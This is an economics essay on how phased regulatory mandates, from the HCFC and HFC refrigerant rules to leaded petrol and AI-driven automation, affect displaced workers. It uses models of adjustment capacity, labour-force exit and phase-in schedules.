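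The first stage of the HCFC phase-out, designed to meet the 10 percent cut due in 2015, permanently closed five of China's 28 producers. Each shut one production line, and about 400 people lost their jobs, or about 80 per line. If the earlier CFC and halon factories employed similar numbers, their 36 closures would have eliminated about 2,900 jobs. This is a rough guess, since older plants may have needed more workers.

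The World Bank reports a much larger total for the first stage, about 1,400 workers. Of these, 1,027 worked for a single company that made polyurethane foam using an HCFC as the blowing agent, and they chose to leave when it moved about 50 kilometres. The same project converted 54 foam companies to other chemicals, and this was the only one that lost workers. The Bank also reports that local urban planning rules required the move. Most of the 1,400 therefore probably lost their jobs because of the relocation, though the conversion may have brought it forward, and about 400 is the fairer count of jobs lost to the chemical cap.

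The second stage, planned for 2018 to 2025, involved closing about ten more lines. The World Bank expected 500 to 800 layoffs among producers and about 200 in the foam industry. With the first stage, the total is 900 to 1,200 production jobs over roughly a decade, fewer than the 1,300 jobs that the lamp maker Ledvance planned to cut in Germany alone in 2017.

The workforce was this small because chemical plants need few people. The first stage removed almost 110,000 tonnes of yearly capacity, some of it idle, and about four jobs per 1,000 tonnes. Some lines could also keep running because HCFC-22 is a raw material for Teflon, and the treaty does not restrict chemicals that a factory converts into something else.

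### What the Multilateral Fund paid for

Developed countries contribute to the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays part of the cost of compliance in developing countries. By November 1999 the fund had received $999 million and paid out almost all of it (Multilateral Fund, 1999). That year it also agreed to pay for closing CFC production in China and India.

The fund paid for production cuts by the tonne. It approved $150 million over ten years for China's CFC plants (edie, an environmental news service, 1999), or about $3 per kilogram of their 1997 output. In 2013 it offered up to $380 million to end Chinese HCFC production by 2030 (UNEP, *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances*, 2013). The first part was a $95 million grant towards a cut of 47,000 tonnes (World Bank, 2013), or about $2 per kilogram.

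Producers received a set price per kilogram for giving up production rights, whether they closed or only cut output. They got the money after an independent check confirmed the reduction. The World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014) describes payments for verified annual reductions.

The fund's rules do not mention severance pay. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, which sets out what the fund may cover, includes patents, new equipment, research and the early retirement of "productive capacity". It also includes retraining when a factory converts to a new chemical and training when a new plant replaces lost capacity, but it has no category for workers at a plant that closes. The committee that runs the fund may agree to other costs, so the list does not rule out paying those workers.

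In China, employers paid the compensation for layoffs. *Social Risk and Mitigation* (Ministry of Environmental Protection, 2017) sets out the rules for the second stage, which follow national labour law. A dismissed worker gets one month's wages for each year of service, and either 30 days' notice or a further month's pay. The World Bank required companies planning layoffs to prepare a compensation plan, but stated in its project document that it did not expect the project to support such plans.

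If the 400 production workers had ten years' service each and earned $800 a month, severance of one month's pay per year of service would have come to $3.2 million, about 3 percent of the $95 million grant. The employers received the grant and may have spent some of it on severance, but the rules did not guarantee that.

Little is known about what happened to these workers afterwards. A study of the first stage found that women and older workers received the same compensation as everyone else, but nobody tracked whether they found new jobs. According to the ministry's own framework, which drew on visits to ten companies, women, older people and those with serious illnesses were also more likely to lose their jobs. Equal compensation does little for a 50-year-old who has more trouble finding another job, as workers at the Winchester lamp plant discovered.

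### More work for technicians

The chemical rules added work for repair technicians. Before the 1990s a technician repairing an air conditioner could let the old gas escape and refill the system. American law has prohibited this for CFCs and HCFCs since July 1992, and since November 1994 anyone who opens a system containing them has needed a certificate. The technician must now use a recovery machine to pump the gas into a cylinder, make the repair and refill the system. A specialist company must purify recovered gas before it can be sold to a new owner.

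The extra labour is easy to underestimate because no company hires anyone specifically to do it. If recovery adds half an hour to a repair and a technician makes four such repairs a week, that is about 100 hours a year, or 5 percent of a full-time job. Across 400,000 workers, roughly the number of heating and cooling mechanics in the United States, it would equal 20,000 full-time jobs. If only a tenth of them did that much recovery work, the total would still be 2,000, more than the expected layoffs on China's HCFC production lines. These figures do not show whether anyone moved from one kind of job to the other, and extra repair work in the United States would not have helped chemical workers laid off in China.

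Converting and replacing old machines also created work. *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page, cites an industry estimate that by 2000 owners had converted or replaced 45 percent of existing chillers, the large air-conditioning units in big buildings. If a chiller lasts 25 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 4 percent wear out each year. At that rate, owners would have replaced 16 to 20 percent between the end of CFC production and 2000 without a deadline, and about 40 percent between the 1990 law and 2000. So the deadline either doubled the pace of replacement or barely changed it, depending on when owners began to act. The other 55 percent still ran on stored and recovered CFCs.

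Each new generation of refrigerant can require another round of conversion and retraining. The Multilateral Fund now accepts applications from companies that converted to HFCs while phasing out earlier chemicals and must now convert again (UNEP). The latest gases for home air conditioners are mildly flammable, so technicians need recovery machines and leak detectors made for these gases. The EPA did not require a new certificate, which kept the barrier to entry low.

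### The American deadlines of 2025 and 2026

The cap on HFCs limits their supply. In October 2023 the EPA added the Technology Transitions Rule, which limits demand by banning new equipment that uses gases with a high warming effect. For home and small commercial air conditioners, the bans on manufacturing and installation were both due to start on 1 January 2025.

Distributors and builders objected that they would be left with units they could not install, particularly ones meant for new houses. In December 2023 the EPA allowed them to install units made or imported before 2025 until 1 January 2026. In autumn 2025 it proposed dropping the installation deadline, and in May 2026 it did so (Turpin (2026), in *EPA Removes R-410A Installation Deadline*). Installers can therefore install the old stock, most of which uses the HFC blend R-410A, until it runs out. A separate rule banned making more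 such units for the American market.

EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) made larger changes elsewhere, extending deadlines or loosening limits for supermarkets, cold storage warehouses, some refrigerated transport and cooling equipment in semiconductor factories. EPA (2026) called the earlier deadlines "burdensome and unrealistic". Companies and trade groups had challenged them in petitions and lawsuits (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule*, 2026).

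The EPA expects the changes to save $976 million in engineering costs, mostly for supermarkets, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A separate proposal would exempt refrigerated trucks and trailers from leak repair rules and save another $1.5 billion, partly because less technicians' work would be needed. If a third of the $1.5 billion were labour at $100 an hour, the lost work would amount to 2,500 person-years.

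The changes left the falling cap on HFC production in place. HARDI, the distributors' trade group, objected to the new rules for commercial refrigeration, warning that demand for HFCs would rise while supply was falling, according to Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*. The figures support this warning, since the cap drops from 60 percent of baseline to 30 percent in 2029 and a supermarket system installed in 2028 will leak for two decades. Owners who get more time now may pay more for refrigerant when they need repairs. The manufacturers' trade group also opposed the changes, and in July NRDC's *Petition for Review* (2026) asked a federal appeals court to examine the rule.

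The 2025 deadline caused a shortage of refrigerant. HVACP Products, a supplier, reported that supply problems with the new mildly flammable refrigerants had led contractors to install HFC systems instead where they could. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the EPA gave weight to similar concerns when it proposed dropping the installation deadline. There is much less evidence of a technician shortage. Trade coverage of the 2026 rule mentions that companies may now change their training plans, but does not report that untrained staff delayed installations.

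### Was it the schedule?

Few people lost their jobs in the switch to new refrigerants, and there are two competing explanations. Phasing the switch may have spread the job cuts over so many years that companies could make them through attrition. Or few jobs may have been at risk, because the substitutes were cheap and the companies that sold the old chemicals also sold the new ones.

The timing of the first phase-out favours the second explanation. The United States brought the end of CFC production forward by four years at short notice. If a slow timetable had been protecting jobs, this change should have caused heavy job losses. Later cost estimates were lower, but this is weak evidence on its own because cost estimates do not count jobs.

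The case of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, gives this more support. Its CFC business was becoming less profitable, and it had already identified promising alternatives that it could sell at higher prices once regulation removed cheap CFCs from the market. In 1988, the year after the Protocol, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont and its British rival ICI then built plants for HFC-134a, the gas that replaced a CFC in car air conditioners. A company in this position can move staff from one product to another, and the move does not show up in lists of closures. General Electric could not do this at Winchester because the replacement lamps came from Chinese factories it did not own.

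Similarly, 53 of the 54 foam companies in China that switched chemicals kept their workers and continued to make foam on modified lines.

The schedule also helped by giving producers several years' notice, and so a reason to invest in substitutes before they could sell many. The rules on existing equipment let owners wait until a machine wore out, which spread out the work of replacing it. When the new gases ran short in 2025, contractors went on installing the old equipment and the government abandoned a deadline, which suggests that a schedule can slip without enough of the substitute.

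Although the national cuts were gradual, most layoffs included every worker on a production line or in a company at once. China met its first 10 percent cut partly by closing five producers completely. Several companies had asked to give up their whole quota, as one would expect from the trading example. Attrition could not have covered a closure, because even if a quarter of the workers on an 80-person line had left voluntarily in the year before it closed, 60 would have remained.

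## Working out what concentrated job losses cost workers

The harm to workers who lost jobs at China's HCFC plants depended on how long they were out of work, whether they found another job, and what it paid. The number of jobs lost does not measure any of these, and all three tend to get worse when many people lose their jobs at about the same time.

### Why the same losses can do more harm

Adjustment capacity is the number of displaced workers who can return to work each year through retraining and hiring. It depends on instructors, training places, careers advisers and vacancies. Governments and employers can increase it, but this takes time.

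This example again uses 20,000 jobs that disappear along an S-shaped adoption curve, and assumes that the region can return 1,500 people a year to work. When the adoption speed κ is 0.30, losses peak at 1,500 a year and nobody has to wait. When κ is 1, losses exceed 1,500 a year for nearly five years, and by the end of that period about 9,500 people are waiting. Someone who loses a job at that point waits more than six years. If all 20,000 jobs disappear on one date, the last person to return to work waits about 13 years. These waits are upper limits, since some workers would retire, move away or give up before their turn came.

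Concentrated job losses also lower wages in the occupations that retrained workers move into, because people who finish retraining at the same time apply for the same kinds of job.

A long wait for a poorly paid job also makes leaving the labor force more attractive. Older workers may retire early, and others may claim disability benefits. Leaving costs workers the most, because they can lose earnings for the rest of their working lives.

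### Levy Yeyati's model, step by step

Levy Yeyati's model combines these effects, and the two speeds in the 20,000-job example come from it. In the model, the transition takes 14.6 years on the slow path (κ = 0.30) and 4.4 years on the fast path (κ = 1).

The model starts from the logistic curve. In it, AI eventually automates 35 percent of all work and has already automated a tenth of that, so on both paths 31.5 percent of the workforce has yet to be displaced.

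The displacement flow is the share of workers who lose their jobs each year. It follows the same formula as the yearly job losses in the 20,000-job example, and peaks at 2.6 percent on the slow path and 8.75 percent on the fast one.

Displaced workers then enter retraining and job search. If U people are waiting and the system can return at most Z people a year to work, the number who succeed each year is

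M = Z · (1 − e^(−ρU/Z)).

Here ρ is the rate at which a worker would get through with no queue. Levy Yeyati set it at 1.26 a year from the records of a federal training programme for American workers, which implies an average time of about nine and a half months. When few people are waiting, successes rise almost in proportion to the number in the queue, but they level off at Z as the queue grows. An invented region with a Z of 1,000 illustrates this.

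| People waiting | Returned to work per year | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 396 | 1.0 year |
| 2,000 | 920 | 2.2 years |
| 4,000 | 994 | 4.0 years |

Doubling the queue from 2,000 to 4,000 adds only 74 successes a year, so nearly all the harm from the extra people comes from longer waits.

Those who succeed move into a sector where wages fall as more workers arrive. Under the model's main assumption, a 10 percent rise in the number of workers there cuts the wage by about 6 percent.

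The last step is the decision to stop looking for work. On average about once every three and a half years, a waiting worker gets a chance to leave the labor force with some support, such as disability insurance. The worker compares the value of leaving with the value of staying in the queue, which depends on the expected wait and the wage at the end of it, so a longer queue or a lower wage leads more people to leave. Levy Yeyati set the strength of this response using evidence from American unemployment benefits. Ten extra weeks of benefits cut the monthly chance that a long-term unemployed person would leave the labor force by about half a percentage point, from 9.3 percent.

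### Exit rises from 8 to 26 percent

On the slow path, 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force for good, compared with 26.0 percent on the fast path. These workers make up about 2.5 and 8.2 percent of the whole workforce, respectively.

Levy Yeyati calculated the 8.0 percent from a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced American workers, then adjusted the model until the slow path reproduced it. The exit rate in the survey ranged from 4 percent for workers aged 20–34 to 18 percent for those aged 55–67. The 26.0 percent is the model's prediction for the same behaviour with a longer queue.

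Faster adoption also has a benefit, because the economy reaches its higher productivity sooner. On the fast path, the average part of the gain arrives about six years earlier. The gain that just pays for the speed is

break-even gain = (extra losses from exit + extra losses from waiting) / extra benefit per unit of productivity gain,

with every term discounted at 4 percent a year. Measured in market output, it comes to 12.0 percent, of which 8.1 points come from exit and 3.8 from time spent waiting and retraining (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). So unless AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least another 12.0 percent, the faster transition loses more output than it gains.

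The welfare measure gives some credit for the time of people who have stopped working, which Levy Yeyati valued at 58 percent of the earnings they gave up, based on an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of wages and hours. This credit reduces the exit cost from 8.1 points to 3.4 and the break-even gain to 7.2 percent. Valuing the time at 30 percent instead raises the break-even gain to 9.5 percent.

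For comparison, the model uses three outside estimates of how much AI will raise productivity: 1.4 percent, based on the hours workers report saving, and 4.1 and 9.4 percent, from a 2024 OECD study. Only the 9.4 percent estimate exceeds the welfare threshold, and none exceeds the output threshold. AI has improved a great deal since the OECD study, so a larger gain is quite possible.

### What one more displaced worker costs the others

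An employer who cuts a job at the peak of the transition lengthens the queue for everyone in it. In the model, one more displaced worker at the peak of the slow path causes losses worth 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker bears 1.22 years of that, and the other 1.29 years fall on other people in the queue, who wait longer or give up as a result.

If the employer makes the same cut five years later, the cost to others is 0.46 years of earnings. Discounting accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in this cost, and the shorter queue accounts for the rest. Including the worker's own losses, waiting five years saves 1.29 years of earnings, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. An employer who pays none of these costs will cut the job early for any gain, but society benefits only if the gain exceeds 1.29 years of average pay.

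These costs depend heavily on capacity.

| Capacity, share of workforce per year | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, output | Cost to others of one more job loss at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 percent | 3.4 percent | 5.5 percent | 0.31 years of earnings |
| 2.63 percent (main case) | 7.2 percent | 12.0 percent | 1.29 years |
| 1.31 percent | 9.0 percent | 15.5 percent | 1.85 years |

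Doubling capacity cuts the cost to others by three-quarters. The penalty for faster adoption also shrinks when capacity is very scarce. With a sixth of the main case's capacity, the welfare threshold falls back to 7.6 percent, because so many people already give up under slow adoption that faster adoption drives out fewer additional people. A low threshold can therefore mean either that the labour market copes well or that it copes badly at any speed.

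### What the model assumes

Nobody has measured adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers the labor market can return to work each year. Levy Yeyati set it equal to the peak flow on the slow path. He also chose the shape of the queue formula without estimating it, though another plausible shape gives a similar threshold of 7.4 percent. In the United States, with a labor force of about 170 million, the main case means returning about 4.5 million displaced workers to work each year. The federal training program served 37,119 dislocated workers in its 2024 program year. Most people find jobs without it, so official training figures are a poor guide to capacity and don't show that 4.5 million is too high.

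The share of work that AI will eventually automate is also an assumption, and it affects the result more than any other. Lowering the share from 35 to 25 percent reduces the welfare threshold to 3.8 percent, and raising it to 45 percent increases the threshold to 9.9 percent. The share has less effect on whether productivity gains exceed the threshold, because AI that automates more work should also raise productivity more. If the gains grow in proportion to the share, the higher OECD estimate exceeds the threshold at all three shares and the lower one at none.

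The model covers only part of the economy. The sector that hires displaced workers has its own technology, so AI does not make its workers more productive or increase demand for their output by making goods cheaper and raising incomes. Including these effects would probably lower the cost of faster adoption.

The model also omits attrition, so every automated job displaces a worker. Including attrition would shorten the queue on both paths, but more on the slow path, so its effect on the threshold is unclear. The model also treats everyone who leaves the labor force as having the same number of working years left, however long they waited, which can overstate lost earnings after long waits.

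Levy Yeyati studied fast adoption in general and did not model mandates. A rule that removes a few thousand jobs would hardly affect a national queue but could overwhelm one town, because a laid-off lamp worker in Winchester could not easily use a training place in another state. For most mandates, U and Z should therefore describe a local labour market or a single occupation.

The 7.2 percent threshold also doesn't settle whether a regulation is worthwhile. Employers who switch only because the law requires it may gain very little, as the last small trucking firms probably did, which makes faster adoption harder to justify. But rules usually aim at benefits that productivity figures leave out, such as cleaner air.

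### Workers who cannot borrow

Limits on borrowing are another reason, besides a queue, to prefer a slower change. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2025) assume that displaced workers take time to move to a new kind of job and that few can borrow against the wages they will earn once they have moved. In their analysis, firms automate too much because they ignore how automation lowers displaced workers' incomes early in the transition, when those workers can least afford it.

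Suppose automating now costs a worker $10,000 this year and brings them $12,000 five years from now. At an interest rate of 3 percent, the later sum is worth about $10,350 today, so the change looks worthwhile. But a worker with rent to pay and no access to credit may discount future money at 15 percent a year. The $12,000 is then worth about $6,000 today, and the same change is a clear loss.

In the model, the government can tax automation but cannot fully compensate the people automation harms, so its best policy is to slow automation, even if it doesn't want to redistribute income. In the 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi calculated that the best policy would raise welfare by 4 percent, and that slowing automation would still bring important gains even with generous social insurance. The government would have much less reason to delay a useful technology if it could lend to every displaced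 worker or fully replace their lost income.

Levy Yeyati's calculation leaves this harm out, because it treats a dollar lost by an unemployed worker as equal to a dollar gained by anyone else. The two results cannot simply be added, but they suggest that a model with both a queue and limits on borrowing would show a higher cost of faster adoption than a model with only one of them.

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) recommend temporary taxes on new technology and imports to make a shock arrive gradually, with the taxes phased out once workers have adjusted. Their formulas account for the possibility that workers who feel less pressure may put less effort into moving, as well as for existing income taxes and assistance programmes.

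Lehr and Restrepo applied the formulas to competition from Chinese imports, the automation of routine jobs and Colombia's 1990 trade liberalization. Colombia's reform is the most like a mandate, because the government chose when to expose its industries, and the formulas implied that a more gradual reform would have been best. But the taxes in these models let a firm that would gain a lot pay and go ahead early, while a legal deadline treats all firms alike. The results therefore support a gradual pace but don't show that a phased mandate is the best way to achieve it.

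### Earnings after American air-quality rules

Measured losses provide a check on these models. *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (Walker, 2013) follows workers after the United States tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The law added a standard for fine airborne particles, and 133 counties were newly in breach of at least one standard. Plants in those counties had to cut emissions only if they emitted the pollutant whose standard was newly breached.

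Walker made three comparisons at once: before and after the regulatory change, between newly regulated counties and others, and between polluting and cleaner plants in the same county. The data covered about 3 million people who worked in manufacturing or utilities in Illinois, Maryland, Washington or Wisconsin in 1990. Walker grouped them by where they worked that year and kept them in those groups when they changed jobs, so the data still counted people who left the industry, whom an average of industry wages would have missed.

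Within five years, employment in the newly regulated sectors was about 15 percent lower than the comparisons implied it would otherwise have been. Average earnings in the affected groups fell by more than 5 percent over three years and began to recover only after about five, according to the labour economics institute IZA's summary of the published study. The total loss equalled 20 percent of a worker's earnings before the rule.

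That average understates what displaced workers lost, because people who kept their jobs lost almost nothing. If the whole loss fell on the 15 percent whose jobs were cut, each lost about 1.3 years of pay. The true figure may be higher, because plants can also shrink by hiring fewer people, in which case the loss fell on fewer workers. Levy Yeyati's estimate of a displaced worker's own loss is similar, at 1.22 years, although the two figures measure somewhat different things.

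Walker's result gives a rough estimate of what faster adoption costs workers in the 20,000-job example, even without a queue. Raising κ from 0.30 to 1 increases layoffs from 5,600 to 13,100. At 1.3 years of pay each, the 7,500 extra layoffs cost workers nearly 10,000 years of earnings, or almost $500 million at $50,000 a year.

Walker estimated that workers nationwide lost $5.4 billion in earnings, which was small compared with the law's benefits. In an earlier draft, Walker's estimate of the losses was higher, but still about a hundredth of most estimates of the health gains. Walker also found in that draft that the losses far exceeded what government programmes paid to compensate workers.

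Comparing neighbouring plants can miss some of the harm, because workers leaving a polluting plant may push down pay at a cleaner one, narrowing the pay gap between them. Walker estimated that manufacturing workers in cleaner plants in the same counties lost only about 1 percent of a year's earnings. Schmitz (2024) modelled a more recent American air-pollution policy, found about 250,000 lost jobs, and showed that ignoring such spillovers overstates job losses in polluting industries and understates them in clean ones.

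### Towns that switched to dial telephones

AT&T usually converted a town to dial telephones all at once, so the change resembled a local deadline. Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,846 American towns and cities with populations of up to 100,000 in 1920, of which 261 had converted by 1940. Similar places often converted at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

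To find out what happened to the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross linked women's census records ten years apart. Such links are normally difficult to make because many women changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood, and then compared towns that had converted with towns that had not.

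Ten years later, operators in converted towns were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a fall of about a third. Those over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators of all ages who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Younger operators were less likely to drop out of work, perhaps because they had invested less in the occupation.

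An earlier US government survey also examined these losses. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, 33 had found jobs in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. The number of young operators had dropped by 50 to 80 percent, removing nearly 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group telephone companies mostly hired from. Yet the share of this group with jobs did not fall. Secretarial and restaurant jobs replaced nearly nine-tenths of the lost operator jobs, though the youngest women more often ended up in restaurants, which paid less. The effect on pay is less clear because the wage data cannot rule out a change of 10 percent in either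 direction.

Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. But employment among young women did fall in the towns the Great Depression hit hardest, as one would expect if a town's capacity to adjust is limited.

This study and Walker's both measure what displaced workers lost relative to similar people whose jobs were safe. Neither compares a fast change with a slow one, so the evidence that speed itself adds to the harm is indirect and comes mainly from the models and the Depression towns. Later entrants adjusted smoothly when dial telephones removed about 2 percent of one group's jobs, but that may not hold for a change as large as the one in Levy Yeyati's model, where almost a third of the whole workforce is still to be displaced.

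### The case for going faster

Delaying adoption also means losing output. In Levy Yeyati's comparison, a 7.2 percent productivity gain that arrives six years earlier is worth about 43 percent of a year's output before discounting. If the gain is 15 percent, the fast path does better on both measures in the main case, even after counting the people who leave the labor force. Some of those people make a reasonable choice to leave, such as a 64-year-old who retires a little early.

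*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper on why firms automate too much, notes that past technological changes have often eventually moved displaced workers into better-paid jobs, and that building data centres and power supplies for AI is creating skilled jobs now. It also notes that displaced workers in past episodes recovered less income than they had lost. Retraining and wage insurance, which tops up pay in a lower-paid new job, would narrow that gap, and in the paper's model they also weaken firms' tendency to automate too much.

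Capacity can also grow with demand. If it grows by 5 percent a year in Levy Yeyati's model, the welfare threshold for the main comparison falls from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. The improvement is small partly because capacity takes time to grow. Displacement peaks after 7.3 years on the slow path, when capacity would be 44 percent larger, but after only 2.2 years on the fast path, when it would be 12 percent larger. For a further acceleration, from a κ of 1 to a κ of 2, growing capacity raises the threshold from 11.0 to 12.2 percent, probably because the faster wave ends before much of the new capacity exists.

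Capacity in the model grows at a steady rate regardless of demand. Real training colleges and employers might respond more strongly to a large wave of job losses, especially one they expected. Telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for operators before or around the time they converted a town, and a law with a published date gives everyone the same opportunity to prepare.

Slowing a rule down also delays its benefits. If Congress had delayed the 1990 air-quality standards to protect the $5.4 billion in earnings, it would have delayed health benefits worth many times as much. A small part of those benefits could have compensated every worker who lost a job.

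## Choosing a phase-in schedule

A government can phase in a rule by giving long notice, dividing the change into steps, starting with some firms or regions, or letting firms use old equipment until it wears out. Some of these methods lower the peak in job losses, while others mainly save owners money.

### What each tool does

| Tool | Whom it protects most | Effect on peak displacement | How it fails |
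|---|---|---|---|
| Long notice | Workers close to retirement, firms that can retool | Lowers it by the number who leave before the date | Factories close early, or firms bet that the date will move |
| Equal steps | Workers whose jobs go in the later steps | Divides it by roughly the number of steps | Whole plants close at a single step |
| Later dates for small firms | Small owners and their staff | Splits one peak into two | Firms stay small, or work moves to exempt firms |
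| Regional staggering | Contractors, and workers who can move or commute | Lowers the national peak but not the local one | Each town still loses its jobs at once |
| Grandfathering | Owners of old equipment, and repairers | Spreads repair losses over the equipment's life, but does nothing for its makers | Owners keep old machines longer than they otherwise would |
| Soft enforcement | Firms that are late | Moves it to the date when penalties begin | Firms that complied on time bear costs that rivals avoid |
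| Tradable allowances | Firms for which complying costs most | Can lower or raise it | Plants that are cheapest to close sell their allowances and shut |
| A date triggered by the share of firms able to comply | Firms that are not ready | Limits it to the jobs at firms that have not switched | Firms delay the rule by not preparing |

Several of these failures occurred in the four earlier cases. Lamp factories closed before the deadline, Chinese refrigerant producers met an early step by shutting down completely, and small trucking companies treated the start of strict enforcement as the real deadline.

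None of those cases included the trigger in the last row. Carnegie Mellon University's *Considering How Many Firms Can Meet Pollutant Standards Can Spur Green Tech* (2020) describes a game-theory model in which a regulator becomes more likely to tighten a standard as more firms become able to meet it. In the model, this rule encourages firms to develop cleaner technology more than a rule that ignores how many firms can comply. A more aggressive version leads more firms to adopt the technology once it exists, but it can discourage them from developing it when competition is intense.

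The model does not cover jobs, but the 20,000-job industry allows a rough estimate. If the rule takes effect when 60 percent of firms have switched, and jobs disappear in proportion to adoption, about 8,000 jobs remain at risk on that date. With a market speed κ of 0.30, adoption takes almost nine years to rise from 10 to 60 percent, and firms that dislike the rule can delay it further by not switching. A fallback date in the law would limit that delay.

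### How much attrition can cover

Suppose that 5 percent of the industry's workers leave each year and employers replace none of them. That is close to the 4.7 percent of American workers who leave the labor force in an average year, so it allows for few moves to other occupations. If employers cut to the permitted number of jobs at the end of each year, then

layoffs = 0.95 × jobs at the start of the year − jobs permitted at the end,

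or zero if the result is negative. The table gives the layoffs under four schedules. "Now" is the day the law takes effect.

| End of year | Single date, no notice | Single date, three years' notice | Five equal steps | Fifteen equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | | 0 | 3,000 | 333 |
| 2 | | 0 | 3,200 | 400 |
| 3 | | 17,148 | 3,400 | 467 |
| 4 | | | 3,600 | 533 |
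| 5 | | | 3,800 | 600 |
| 6 | | | | 667 |
| 7 | | | | 733 |
| 8 | | | | 800 |
| 9 | | | | 867 |
| 10 | | | | 933 |
| 11 | | | | 1,000 |
| 12 | | | | 1,067 |
| 13 | | | | 1,133 |
| 14 | | | | 1,200 |
| 15 | | | | 1,267 |
| Total | 20,000 | 17,148 | 17,000 | 12,000 |

Giving three years' notice of a mandate and phasing it in over five equal steps each avoid about 3,000 layoffs. But the largest job loss in any one year is 17,148 with notice and 3,800 with steps.

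Under equal steps, layoffs grow each year because the 5 percent of workers who leave without being laid off amount to fewer people as the workforce shrinks. Larger cuts at the start even this out. If the five-step schedule removed 4,420 jobs in the first year and gradually fewer each year, down to 3,600 in the last, layoffs would be about 3,420 every year.

A schedule that minimises the peak does not minimise total layoffs. A single date with fifteen years' notice would lead to 9,266 layoffs, all on one day, compared with 12,000 under fifteen steps. The total would be lower because nobody would lose a job before that date.

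The results depend on employers freezing hiring, which would leave them doing the old work with 14 percent fewer people by the end of a three-year notice period. If they can't manage that and have to replace everyone who leaves with permanent staff, notice prevents no layoffs. They could hire temporary staff until the legal date, but those workers would then lose their jobs instead. However, notice may encourage people to leave sooner. At 10.6 percent a year, the average American rate when moves to other occupations are included, departures over three years would cover 5,700 jobs instead of 2,850.

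### Lead in American petrol

The removal of lead from American petrol used most of the tools in the table. Lead was a cheap way for refineries to raise octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine. *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell, 2001) sets out the federal timetable.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Petrol stations must offer unleaded fuel for new cars with catalytic converters |
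| October 1979 | Refineries may average no more than 0.5 grams of lead per gallon across all their petrol, with looser limits for small refineries |
| November 1982 | The limit becomes 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol, and refineries may trade lead permits |
| July 1983 | The last special limits for very small refineries end |
| 1985 | Refineries may save unused permits for later |
| July 1985 | The limit falls to 0.5 grams |
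| January 1986 | The limit falls to 0.1 grams |
| January 1988 | Trading ends, and every refinery must meet the limit itself |
| January 1996 | A ban on lead in motor petrol takes effect |

Older cars could keep using leaded petrol, and much of the decline in lead came from drivers replacing them. The special limits for small refineries ranged from 2.65 grams for the smallest, more than five times the general limit, to 0.8 grams for the largest. A scale like this gives a refinery near a threshold a reason not to grow. The special limits applied only if the parent company was also small, so a large company could not qualify by owning small refineries.

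Kerr and Newell followed 378 refineries from 1971 to 1995 and recorded when they installed isomerization, a process that raises octane without lead, though only 63 did. The process had little other use, so its spread is a good measure of how refineries responded to the lead rules. They estimated how likely a refinery without the process was to install it in a given year.

A 10 percent increase in the strictness of the lead rules was associated with about a 40 percent increase in the likelihood of adoption. This effect was large enough for the rules to explain almost all adoption. When each refinery had to meet the limit itself, technically complex refineries, which could install the process more cheaply, were about six times more likely to adopt it than simple ones.

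Trading widened that gap because refineries with high costs could buy permits and postpone the investment. Small, simple refineries almost never adopted while the rules were flexible. For the refineries with the highest costs, trading worked like a later deadline, and the government did not have to identify them. That extra time ended for all of them at once, at the start of 1988.

One weakness of the comparison is that Kerr and Newell also counted 1971 to 1978 as flexible years, although no limit on refineries was yet binding. Some of the contrast may therefore reflect whether a limit was binding, although they controlled for how strict the rules were. When they tested different dates for the change in behaviour, the model fitted best with a break at the end of 1987, when trading stopped, which supports their explanation.

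They did not measure jobs. Refinery closures would not be a good substitute measure, because many small refineries closed after 1981, when the government removed price controls that had favoured them.

### Incentives or requirements?

A subsidy lets each firm choose when to switch, which tends to spread out job losses, but a government will prefer it to a requirement only if firms respond. Antolín-López, York and colleagues (2026), in *Why Companies Adopt New Technology Before It Pays Off*, compared the two for electric utilities in 27 European Union countries from 1998 to 2009, when renewable power still cost more than fossil-fuel power. Guaranteed prices for renewable power and competitive tenders were both associated with significantly more renewable capacity at established utilities. Quotas, which required a set share of power to be renewable, had no significant effect by themselves.

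Quotas worked better in countries where surveys found strong support for protecting the environment. Sweden introduced a strict quota in 2003, and by 2009 wind and biomass had more than doubled their share of capacity.

These results are cross-country correlations, and the measure leaves out independent producers. If a utility could meet its quota by buying power from one of them, the quota would have worked, but its effect wouldn't appear in the data. The lead rules applied to each refinery's own output, and their strictness had a large effect. Requirements seem to work when the firm itself has to change and can't avoid the rule, as with trucks that inspectors could take off the road.

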